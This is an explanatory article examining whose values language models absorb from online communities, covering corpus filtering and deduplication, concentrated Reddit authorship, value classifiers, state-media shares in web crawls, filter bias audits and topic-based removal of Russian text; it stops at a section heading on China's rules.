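# Whose values language models learn from online communities, and whether value labels can guide the choice of training text

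## How online text becomes training data, and what it means for text to express a value

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words, mostly from the web. Part of the corpus is community text, which is posts and comments by members of an online group, such as a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit). People who write more online therefore supply more of the text that models learn from.

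Psychologists have long sorted the values people hold into types, and software can now label text in a similar way, for example by marking a post as favouring or opposing tradition. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) labelled millions of Reddit posts this way and suggested that knowing a community's values could inform decisions about using its text in training. Whether that is a good idea depends on whose text gets into the training data, whose values appear in a model's answers, and whether choosing text by its value labels can change the values in those answers.

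### From a forum post to a corpus

In an invented example, a member of a forum about homeowners' associations, the bodies that set rules for many American housing developments, complains about a fine for painting a front door blue. Other members upvote the post, which makes it more visible. Anyone who later collects the text can also use the votes as an easy sign of quality. Borenstein and colleagues, for example, discarded posts and comments with fewer than ten upvotes. A forum's majority therefore has some influence over which posts are seen and collected before any AI developer has looked at them.

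A developer can get online posts by crawling, which means using a program to copy web pages in bulk, or by paying for them. In February 2024 Reddit announced a licence for Google worth $60 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Reddit also has a deal with OpenAI, and in October 2025 it sued Perplexity AI and three other companies over alleged scraping, as The Star reported in *Reddit's holiday-quarter forecast shows AI ad strategy paying off* (2025). Its mid-2026 results included no new licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Free copying may also get harder. Vargas (2026) reported in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit would start testing a login-only mode, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it.

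Many developers say little about what happens next, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a model family at the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out addresses on a blocklist for spam and adult content, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English. That cut the pool by 84.6 percent, to 38.8 billion documents. The complaint about the door would probably remain in the pool, but the language filter would remove it if it were written in Spanish.

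The next step was deduplication, the removal of copies. Exact copies made up 67 percent of the remaining documents, and near-identical pages made up 23 percent of what was left once those were gone. A last pass for repeated passages brought the pool to 9.7 billion documents. A post that fifty websites have copied now counts roughly once. Ettinger and colleagues knew they were discarding information about quality, since text that many sites copy tends to be somewhat better, but they wanted to control repetition themselves.

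They did so by sorting the pool into 24 topics and giving each document a quality score. The scoring program had learned from good and bad examples. The good ones were mostly exchanges with chat assistants, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the bad ones came from general web text. "Quality" here means roughly how much a document resembles a helpful explanation, so an angry paragraph about a door may well score poorly.

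To set the share of each topic, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best prediction. That mixture had much larger shares of science, mathematics and software than the web does. The team did not measure values at any point in this procedure, but because the shares must add up to one, a larger share for software leaves less room for other text, including people's arguments about their neighbours.

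Within a topic, a document's score determined how often the model saw it, up to seven times. In an illustrative curve from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40 percent of documents are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times each. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which reports a fully auditable training run for a smaller model, more simply weighted each source by its size. It trained on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) out of about 450 billion, so no document was repeated. A copied post could still appear more than once, because it did not remove near-duplicates shared between two of its large web sources. How often a model sees a given post therefore depends on how its developers select and repeat documents.

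Some posts also reappear in rewritten form. For a short training stage after the main one, Ettinger and colleagues had a model rewrite posts and comments from academically relevant subreddits as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9 percent of that stage's text. The facts in a post can survive this rewriting, but it is harder to see how the writer's attitude would.

### What prediction teaches, and what later training adds

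Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of the corpus. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

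Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 posts about homeowners' associations. Residents wrote 900 of them on their own forum, and 90 percent of those are hostile. Board members wrote the other 100 on theirs, and 20 percent of those are hostile. That makes 830 hostile posts in total. If a model with no other information gives probability *q* to a hostile continuation, its average penalty is −0.83 log *q* − 0.17 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.83. An ideal predictor would therefore write hostile text 83 percent of the time. If the software running the model always picks the most likely continuation, the model would write hostile text every time.

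Now suppose the text opens with the name of the board members' forum, or just sounds like a board member. The best prediction drops to 20 percent hostile, and a model that didn't use this clue would receive a higher penalty. Prediction therefore rewards a model for learning when to produce minority opinions, not only for matching the average. Deleting the board members' forum would raise the default only from 83 to 90 percent hostile, but it would remove the text that shows how board members argue. Real models only approximate this arithmetic, and they can pick up some of the same arguments elsewhere, but the choice of text can still affect what a model is able to imitate much more than what it says by default.

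Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this meant training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest thinking of pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many different characters, and of post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant.

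If that is right, the corpus matters even for a heavily post-trained model, because the Assistant is built from characters that people wrote. Anthropic, the AI company that published this account, is confident that the account captures an important part of how assistants behave but less sure that it is complete. Post-training might also give a model goals that belong to no simulated character, and models with longer post-training might resemble characters less. Both possibilities are reasons to expect less from changing the corpus.

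### Ten values on a circle

The value labels mostly come from a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes ten values, which he treats as desirable goals that apply across situations and that each person ranks by importance. The examples below paraphrase the theory's short questionnaire in the European Social Survey, as documented by GESIS, a German social science institute.

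| Value | Goal | A person who holds it, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | likes to make their own decisions |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | looks for adventures and takes risks |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | seizes any opportunity for fun |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | hopes others will notice their successes |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | wants others to do as they say |
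| Security | Safety and stability | wants a strong state that protects its citizens |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that upset others or break norms | follows rules even when unobserved |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | keeps the customs of their family or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | is loyal to friends |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | wants equal treatment for everyone in the world |

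The order matters because the values form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. One action can often serve two neighbouring values, as when a promotion brings both success and authority. Values on opposite sides conflict. Power is opposite universalism, for example, because it is hard to dominate people and protect everyone's welfare by the same act. Schwartz summarises the circle with two contrasts: power and achievement against universalism and benevolence, and self-direction and stimulation against security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism belongs partly with openness to new experience and partly with self-interest. Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations.

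Neighbouring values on the circle can be hard to separate. In the German data that GESIS analysed, the estimated correlation was 0.98 between power and achievement, and 0.92 between conformity and tradition. Even a questionnaire designed to measure these values barely separates power from achievement, so a program working from one forum post will have trouble separating them too. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, but the Reddit labels use the original ten.

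A person's ranking of values also matters more than any single score. GESIS advises researchers who compare people to subtract each person's average across all the questions, because a value's importance relative to that person's other values shapes their attitudes. A post about a door contains no such ranking because it concerns only one fine.

### What a value classifier does

A value classifier is a program that assigns value labels to a text. The one Borenstein and colleagues built first pairs the text with the name of each of ten values and estimates relevance, the probability that the text concerns that value, whether for or against. The ten estimates are independent, so a text can concern several values or none. For each value with relevance above 0.5, another model then estimates stance, from −1 (against the value) to +1 (for it). Averaging these estimates over a sample of a subreddit's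 posts and comments gives a profile of the community.

For the complaint about the door, a good classifier should return high relevance and a negative stance for conformity, and probably a positive stance for self-direction. Both models learned from hand-labelled texts, and people often disagree about such labels, which limits how accurate any classifier can be.

### Four meanings of "the values in a text"

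Even a perfect classifier would leave room for confusion, because people use "the values in a text" to mean at least four different things.

A text can mention a value without endorsing it. The complaint about the fine and a post by the board member who issued it are both about rule-following. Relevance measures only whether a text concerns a value, while stance is an attempt to measure whether the text endorses it. Borenstein and colleagues found that posts in both r/religion and r/atheism discuss tradition often and, on balance, negatively. A developer who selected forums by relevance alone to add more traditional voices to a corpus would therefore include r/atheism.

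The values a text expresses may also differ from those its author holds. The owner of the blue door may be a stickler for rules who thinks this particular one is stupid. People also post to amuse, to provoke or to fit in, and those who post are not a random sample of any population. When Borenstein and colleagues compared the values expressed in countries' subreddits with questionnaire results from the same countries, they found no correlation. A text's value label is therefore weak evidence of its author's values, and even weaker evidence of the values of the author's compatriots.

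Finally, the values that a model's answers favour have to be measured in the answers themselves, because they cannot be determined from the corpus. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measures political opinions separately in documents and in models' answers. For the documents, it takes the number supporting a policy minus the number opposing it, divided by the total of both. For the models, it uses repeated answers to 239 political statements in several wordings. The two measures correlated strongly across eight policy issues, at 0.88. But eight issues are few, positions on migration or welfare are not Schwartz values, and a correlation cannot show which documents, if any, produced the answers.

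### Over-representation

People who complain about whose values a model has absorbed often claim that some group is over-represented in the corpus. This means that the group's share of the corpus is larger than its share of a reference population, so the claim is unclear until someone names that population. Suppose a group wrote 12 percent of a corpus and makes up 3 percent of the world's adults but 12 percent of the people who write in English online. It is over-represented by a factor of four relative to the world's adults, but proportionately represented relative to people who write in English online.

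Survey researchers decide which population they want to represent before they collect data. The European Social Survey samples from everyone aged 15 and over living in a private household in the countries it covers, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. A web corpus has no population defined in this way. Keeping only English text excludes most people if the corpus is meant to represent humanity, but not if it is meant to represent English speakers.

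A group's share of the corpus also needs a definition. A forum with a few prolific members can supply a large share of the words but a tiny share of the authors. If a developer repeats some documents seven times and drops others, a group's share of the collected text may also differ substantially from its share of the text used for training.

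## Who writes the text that models are trained on

Most people who visit a forum never write on it. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comment sections, cites a rule of thumb that about 90 percent of users only read. In the study's data, most commenters posted once or twice.

A minority of users also writes most of the comments on Reddit. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, counted the comments posted there in 2021. In a typical month, about 10 million people commented. Roughly half wrote a single comment, while the most active 20 percent wrote 84 percent of the comments.

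The imbalance grows with the size of the forum, although it seems to level off in the very largest ones. If *U* people comment in a subreddit during a month, they write roughly *U* + 0.33 × *U*^1.27 comments in total. That is about two comments each in a subreddit with 100 commenters, five each with 10,000, and fifteen each with a million, and a small group writes most of the additional comments. People seem to behave differently in large forums. Large forums are also more likely to include a few very prolific commenters by chance, but this seems to explain little of the imbalance. When Machado and colleagues randomly reassigned people to subreddits while keeping the amount each person wrote, the differences between large and small subreddits almost disappeared.

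Suppose 1,000 residents read the homeowners' forum, and exactly half of them want to abolish their association. In one month, 100 of the residents write 1,000 comments. The 20 most active write 42 each, and the other 80 write two each. If 16 of the 20 most active writers and half of the other 80 want abolition, then 16 × 42 + 40 × 2 = 752 comments favour it. About 75 percent of the comments therefore favour abolition, although only half of the readers do, and 16 people wrote about two thirds of all the comments.

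The skew appears only because the heavy writers differ from everyone else. If ten of the 20 had been abolitionists, the comments would have split evenly too. Unequal participation therefore makes the balance of opinion in a corpus depend on very few people, but doesn't bias it in any particular direction.

A developer could reduce the problem by capping how much text each author supplies. With a limit of two comments per person, the abolitionists' share in the example falls from 75 to 56 percent. But a cap requires knowing who wrote what, and large web corpora are organized by page rather than by author. None of the steps Ettinger and colleagues describe for Olmo 3 counts authors.

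### Who uses Reddit, and what its users once selected

In the first half of 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults and found that 25 percent ever use Reddit, including 40 percent of those under 30 and 6 percent of those aged 65 and over. Among college graduates, 36 percent use the site, compared with 12 percent of people who never went to college. Use was also higher among people with household incomes above $100,000 than among those with less than $30,000 (36 against 16 percent), and among Democrats than Republicans (32 against 20 percent). Men were slightly more likely than women to use it (27 against 23 percent).

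These figures describe people who use Reddit at all, and most users write little, so the heavy writers could be quite different. The figures also cover only the United States, while Reddit had 130.3 million daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Reddit earned about 80 percent of its revenue in the US, but that share depends on what advertisers will pay in each country, so we can't use it to work out where the writers live.

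Reddit's users have also influenced which text by other people goes into training data. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, OpenAI built a corpus called WebText from web pages that had been linked on Reddit in posts with at least three karma, a score based on upvotes minus downvotes. Journalists, bloggers and companies wrote most of these pages, and many of them may never have used Reddit. The Pew Research Center found that only 11 percent of American adults used the site in February 2019. Three karma is a low threshold, so pages were probably left out more often because nobody on Reddit had linked to them than because users disliked them.

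### How much of a corpus comes from forums

Forums make up a much smaller share of current corpora than commonly assumed, although developers rarely publish an exact figure. Common Crawl supplies 76.1 percent of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the main corpus for Olmo 3, academic PDFs supply 13.6 percent, and computer code supplies 6.9 percent. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 percent. Ettinger and colleagues list no separate source for forums, so any forum pages are counted in the Common Crawl share.

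An earlier corpus from the same institute did list Reddit separately. Reddit supplied 89 billion of the corpus's roughly 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.9 percent, but 8.6 percent of its documents, because posts are short. Someone who complains that Reddit is over-represented could therefore cite either share, though the share of documents is about three times the share of tokens.

Developers could measure the forum share of newer corpora. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained programs to sort web pages by topic and by format. One of the 24 formats is question-and-answer forums. Another combines comment sections with discussion forums, because the language models that supplied the labels had trouble telling them apart. The Olmo team divided its web text by topic but not by format, so its categories don't show how much of the text came from forums.

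Businesses and other organisations probably write far more of the web than forum members do. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) classified documents from more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots, up to August 2023, and found that over 65 percent were news articles, blogs, or homepages for organisations, products and individuals. The text is also spread across millions of sites. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues found about 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million sites with fewer.

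Reddit arguments, then, make up only a minority of a model's corpus. But forums probably supply a larger share of the corpus's opinions than of its words, because pages such as a plumbing company's homepage contain few opinions on subjects outside the business.

The forum share also depends on what a developer wants the model to be good at. Wettig and colleagues looked for the mix of text formats that would best prepare a small model for each of two tests. The best mix for MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, had extra academic writing and question-and-answer forums, while the best mix for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had many more tutorials. A developer who cares only about exam scores can end up giving more weight to people who answer strangers' questions online without considering those people's values.

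### State media in the crawl

Governments also write for the web. The largest audit of their output, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026), looked for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, operates or heavily influences. This broad category includes both the BBC and RT, the Russian broadcaster.

Li and colleagues began with State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for each outlet and checked them by hand, which left 1,183. They then pulled every matching page from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora of filtered Common Crawl text, the first in English and the second in other languages. After they dropped countries and languages with few pages, their dataset, WorldStateMedia, held 118 million articles from 136 countries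 in 114 languages. About half are repeats of articles that appeared in several crawls. The researchers kept the repeats because the corpora contain them too.

For most of the analysis they reduced the database's seven levels of control to two, independent and controlled. In the English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages over the same period, after a peak of about 0.6 percent in early 2017. Multiplying these figures together gives the approximate number of pages of each kind in every 100,000 English pages:

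| Crawl | Independent state media | Controlled state media |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 220 | 140 |
| Early 2017 | 240 | 360 |
| 2025 | 13 | 177 |

Controlled outlets' page count more than doubled around 2016, but their share of the English web has roughly halved since then. They came to dominate state media in the latest crawls because independent outlets almost vanished from them. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of web crawlers, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold from late 2024 while the number of controlled pages changed far less. They infer this from page counts and acknowledge that other changes in what Common Crawl collects may have affected the trend. Opting out is still the most natural explanation for a sudden drop that mostly affected independent outlets.

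The 93 percent figure also depends partly on how the database classifies one US agency. Li and colleagues applied the database's 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. This change affects about 9 million English pages, more than all of Russia's. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 percent.

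State media are far more prominent in languages with little other text online. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Language | State media, % of all pages | Controlled outlets, % of state-media pages | Controlled outlets, % of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
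| Hausa | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |

Māori and Khmer have the same share of state media, but all of it in Māori comes from independent public broadcasters, while most of it in Khmer comes from controlled outlets. A controlled outlet doesn't necessarily belong to the government of the language's speakers. For example, Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster long known for its Uyghur service, counts as controlled under the 2025 ratings. State media publish a great deal in Russian and Chinese, but their share is only 1.0 percent in Russian and 0.2 percent in Chinese because there is so much other text.

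The amount a government publishes in a foreign language also matters. Li and colleagues compared state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine and found 215,984 distinct English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. On most topics to do with Crimea, 95 to 99 percent of the factual statements extracted from these articles came from Russian outlets. A Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The numbers were much closer in the two countries' own languages, at about 31,000 Russian articles and 18,000 Ukrainian ones. Russia has far more influence over English state-media text about the war than over the text its neighbours read, because it publishes so much more in English than Ukraine does.

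None of this shows that state media change how models describe the world. Less than one page in a hundred is a small share for an English-language model, although Li and colleagues note that it would be fairer to compare state media with other news, a share they did not calculate. They tested a more direct route, in which software looks up articles and gives them to a model along with the question. They asked four models, all from 2024, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Giving the models a country's state media shifted their answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. Looking up Wikipedia nearly always brought the answers closer to Wikipedia's account of the territory, while looking up state media moved them further from that account in half of the settings. This test does not show whether state media have a similar effect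 through pretraining, but Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated text made models' answers more favourable to China's government.

### Who withholds text and who gives it away

Publishers who refuse to be crawled are not a random sample, as the near-disappearance of independent state media from English crawls illustrates. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep its articles from AI companies, while a government that wants foreigners to read its version of events has a reason to let crawlers copy it. When developers respect refusals, as they arguably should, the remaining text comes disproportionately from people who want it copied or haven't thought about it. A corpus can therefore become less representative of what people write even though nobody selected it for its opinions.

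Blocking crawlers in 2025 doesn't remove the pages that a crawler copied in 2015. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, ending in December 2024, and many of these were taken before the independent outlets began blocking crawlers. A developer who used only the newest crawls would start with a very different selection of news. The older snapshots are better balanced, but they include text from publishers that have since opted out.

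Forum writers usually don't make this choice themselves. When Reddit licenses its posts to Google or tests a login wall, one company decides for millions of writers, including the sixteen who dominate the homeowners' forum and the other eighty. Licensing is still a small part of Reddit's business. Advertising brought in $847 million of its $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, so licensing earned at most $48 million. European law may give individual writers some protection. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines confirming that data-protection law applies to scraping personal data for generative AI, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026).

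### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check very little about who wrote the text that commercial models are trained on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary by March 2026.

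Enforcement began in August 2026, and more summaries appeared. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it had crawled, although the official template includes a question about them. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train its model Claude, but AIAL found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which sites it had scraped.

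Most developers mention Common Crawl, but not which snapshots they used. The balance between independent and controlled outlets changed so much in late 2024 that the snapshot dates would reveal a good deal about whose news a model learned from.

The count has since risen to 80 summaries, and 46 models still lack one, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The best grades went mostly to small or publicly minded projects such as Pleias, a French company, and Apertus, a Swiss model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+. AIAL designed its grades for people who want to exercise legal rights over their text, such as copyright holders. Someone who wanted to know which communities wrote the corpus would learn even less from most of the summaries.

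Developers may be reluctant to disclose their training data partly because, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests, they don't want to admit that they all pretrain on essentially the same public data. If their public data is that similar, open corpora are a fair guide to the web text behind commercial models, though less so to text that companies have bought. Google and OpenAI both have deals with Reddit, so forum posts could make up a larger share of their corpora than of any open one.

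## What filters and viewpoint rules already remove

Much of the text that developers discard is spam or repetition. But some filters remove text based on its wording or subject, and these can remove more of one group's writing than another's, even if nobody intended it. Some developers also remove text because of the views they expect it to contain, as Chinese standards call for.

### How three kinds of filter decide

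In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word blocklists and two toxicity classifiers on a sentence from Common Crawl. The sentence describes how people examine a wart by scraping off a little rough skin until they can see tiny blood clots.

A word blocklist is a list of forbidden terms, and the program removes any text that contains one of them, regardless of the rest of the text. One of the two lists, Hatebase, contains racist and misogynist slurs. The other, Shutterstock, contains sexual vocabulary, and developers used it to clean C4, a well-known web corpus. The wart sentence passed both filters because it contains no term from either list. It would have failed if the wart had been on a body part named in the Shutterstock list.

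A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless. It scores each new text, and the developer removes texts that score above some threshold. The classifier built for Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, flagged the wart sentence, presumably because words like "scrape" and "blood" are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones. The other classifier, HateBERT, was trained further on posts from communities that Reddit banned for abuse, and it did not flag the sentence.

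A quality classifier compares a text with writing that the developer considers good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Their good examples were 240 million words, drawn equally from books, Wikipedia and an open copy of WebText, the corpus of pages linked on Reddit. They trained the classifier to distinguish these from 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl text, and it learned a weight for each word and short phrase. To score a text, it adds up the weights of the text's words and phrases to get a total *s*. It then calculates 1/(1 + e^−*s*), the estimated probability that the text comes from the good examples rather than the ordinary web.

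Stranisci and colleagues did not test a quality classifier, but whether one kept the wart sentence would probably depend on the rest of the page. Gururangan and colleagues found that school newspaper opinion pieces tended to score about 9 percentage points higher when they were twice as long. An encyclopedia article on warts should therefore score higher than a two-line forum answer containing the same sentence.

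### Flag rates for people and places

Stranisci and colleagues took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 crawl and picked out sentences that mention gender or regional origin, by matching terms and looking up named people in Wikidata, a public database. Besides the four filters, they tested three guardrails, programs that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. The table shows the percentage of mentions of each group that each system flagged. Cisgender means not transgender.

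| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Sexual-word blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase | Slur blocklist | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma | Toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | Toxicity classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-Guard | Guardrail | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
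| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, but only one of the four filters did. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups, but their figures don't fully support this. Some of the gap for the sexual-word blocklist probably comes from pornography, since adult sites also use words for transgender people. The audit doesn't separate pornographic pages from pages such as a news report about a transgender politician, so the gap alone can't show how many flags were mistakes.

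The denominator of the percentages is also unclear. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated them among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100 percent, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77.3 percent.

A blocklist's share of the flagged sentences is a poor measure of how much text it removes. Suppose the filters together flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 300 of 1,000 about another. A blocklist that flagged 77 of the 100 and 147 of the 300 would have rates of 77 and 49 percent, but it would remove almost twice as much text about the second group. The audit therefore doesn't show that a blocklist removes three quarters of web text about transgender people.

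The regional figures need even more caution. The sexual-word blocklist flagged 99.3 percent of Central American mentions, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for other regions. Stranisci and colleagues report only that each region they analysed had at least 50 sentences. The percentages for Eastern Europe exactly match a sample of 63 sentences. Central America must have at least 400, because one filter flagged 0.2 percent of them, but nearly identical results for hundreds of sentences suggest that the sentences themselves are nearly identical. A few adult sites that repeat the same listing could produce them. The margins of error would not reflect this repetition, because they are calculated as if every sentence were independent.

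Two linguistics students on internships read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one, to check whether the flags were justified. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrails flagged. But Stranisci and colleagues had chosen extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so clear cases are rarer in this sample than in a real corpus, and the 88.5 percent is not an error rate for filters in general.

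The students didn't always agree with each other either. They gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, but both usually chose to keep the text, so they would have agreed about 72 percent of the time by chance. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.46. Some of their reasons would surprise a developer. They wanted to keep an escort advertisement from Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but remove an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified them.

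Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guardrail judged between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe. About two thirds of Llama-Guard's flags were for copyright or privacy, which none of the four filters checks for. All three guardrails also flagged a sentence accusing the Democrats of using asylum to bring in voters, which no filter flagged. The students kept 54 sentences because removing them would lose a political viewpoint. On political opinion, the checks on a chatbot's conversations may be stricter than the filters on its training corpus.

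### What a quality filter rewards

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, and matched 968 of the schools to census data. Newspapers from richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher, but each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, doubling local home values or raising the share of adults with degrees by 17 percentage points was associated with an average score 1 percentage point higher. Together, the factors explained 14 percent of the variation in average scores between schools.

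Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Texts that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites had similar scores, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan fiction, so a high score did not mean that a text was accurate or admired.

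Through WebText, Reddit's users also influenced how this filter scored the rest of the web. In the open copy of WebText, 1 percent of the websites supplied 75 percent of the documents, and the BBC and The Guardian supplied the most.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of writing than school newspapers. The researchers used 10.3 million websites on which the owners describe themselves, and ran another page from each site through ten quality and language filters. One of the quality filters was trained only on pages linked on Reddit. When the researchers kept the 10 percent of pages that it scored highest, 43 percent of pages by self-described game developers remained. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring 10 percent, they lost 31 percent of pages by home inspectors. The filter has no rule about occupations, but writing about software apparently resembles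 what Reddit users liked to share more than writing about home inspection does.

Lucy and colleagues found that a common set of rules about length, repetition and ordinary English words removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. They had expected organisations, which have paid editors, to do better. The rules slightly favour personal writing, though organisations still ran three quarters of the websites in the sample.

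Developers would be less likely to expect the effects of the language filters. One filter removed pages from East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed another test for English. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others only contained foreign names. Another filter gave its highest English scores disproportionately to religious writers. Keeping only the top-scoring 10 percent of all pages retained 32 percent of those by self-described Christians. A tool for recognising English can therefore change how much religious writing a corpus contains. In practice, developers set much looser cutoffs for English, so the effect should be far smaller. They also combine several filters, while Lucy and colleagues tested each one separately.

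### Dropping Russian text by topic

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe deliberately removing political text from the training data of TildeOpen, a Latvian model for 34 European languages. They explain that Russian state-controlled media spread propaganda across the web, which then contaminates language models. They first blocked websites linked to propaganda, using bans by bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they sorted it into 200 topic clusters and dropped those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

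This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. The model's corpus has 77.5 billion distinct tokens of Russian. If the dropped documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, more than all of the corpus's distinct Macedonian text.

The sorting method, latent Dirichlet allocation, finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each document as a mixture of these groups. Articles for and against the invasion of Ukraine both mention the army, Kyiv and sanctions, so they tend to end up in the same clusters. The method can detect that a text is about the war, but not which side it takes. Dropping a war cluster therefore removes reporting by exiled Russian journalists and accounts by Russian-speaking Ukrainians along with the Kremlin's version. Dropping the LGBT clusters removes hostile propaganda, but also what gay Russians write about their own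 lives, which Russian law already restricts.

The loss of dissenting text might be small if state media and their imitators dominated those clusters. Bergmanis and colleagues give no estimate of the loss in their account of the filtering, although they could easily have made one by reading a few hundred of the dropped documents. The topic filter also covered only Russian. Li and colleagues found about seven times as many distinct articles in English as in Russian from Russia's state-controlled outlets, so a large share of the propaganda could reach the model in English unless the website blocks caught it. The model can still learn about the war from Ukrainian or Polish text, but it gets far less text in which Russian speakers argue about the war among themselves.

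### China's rules for training text

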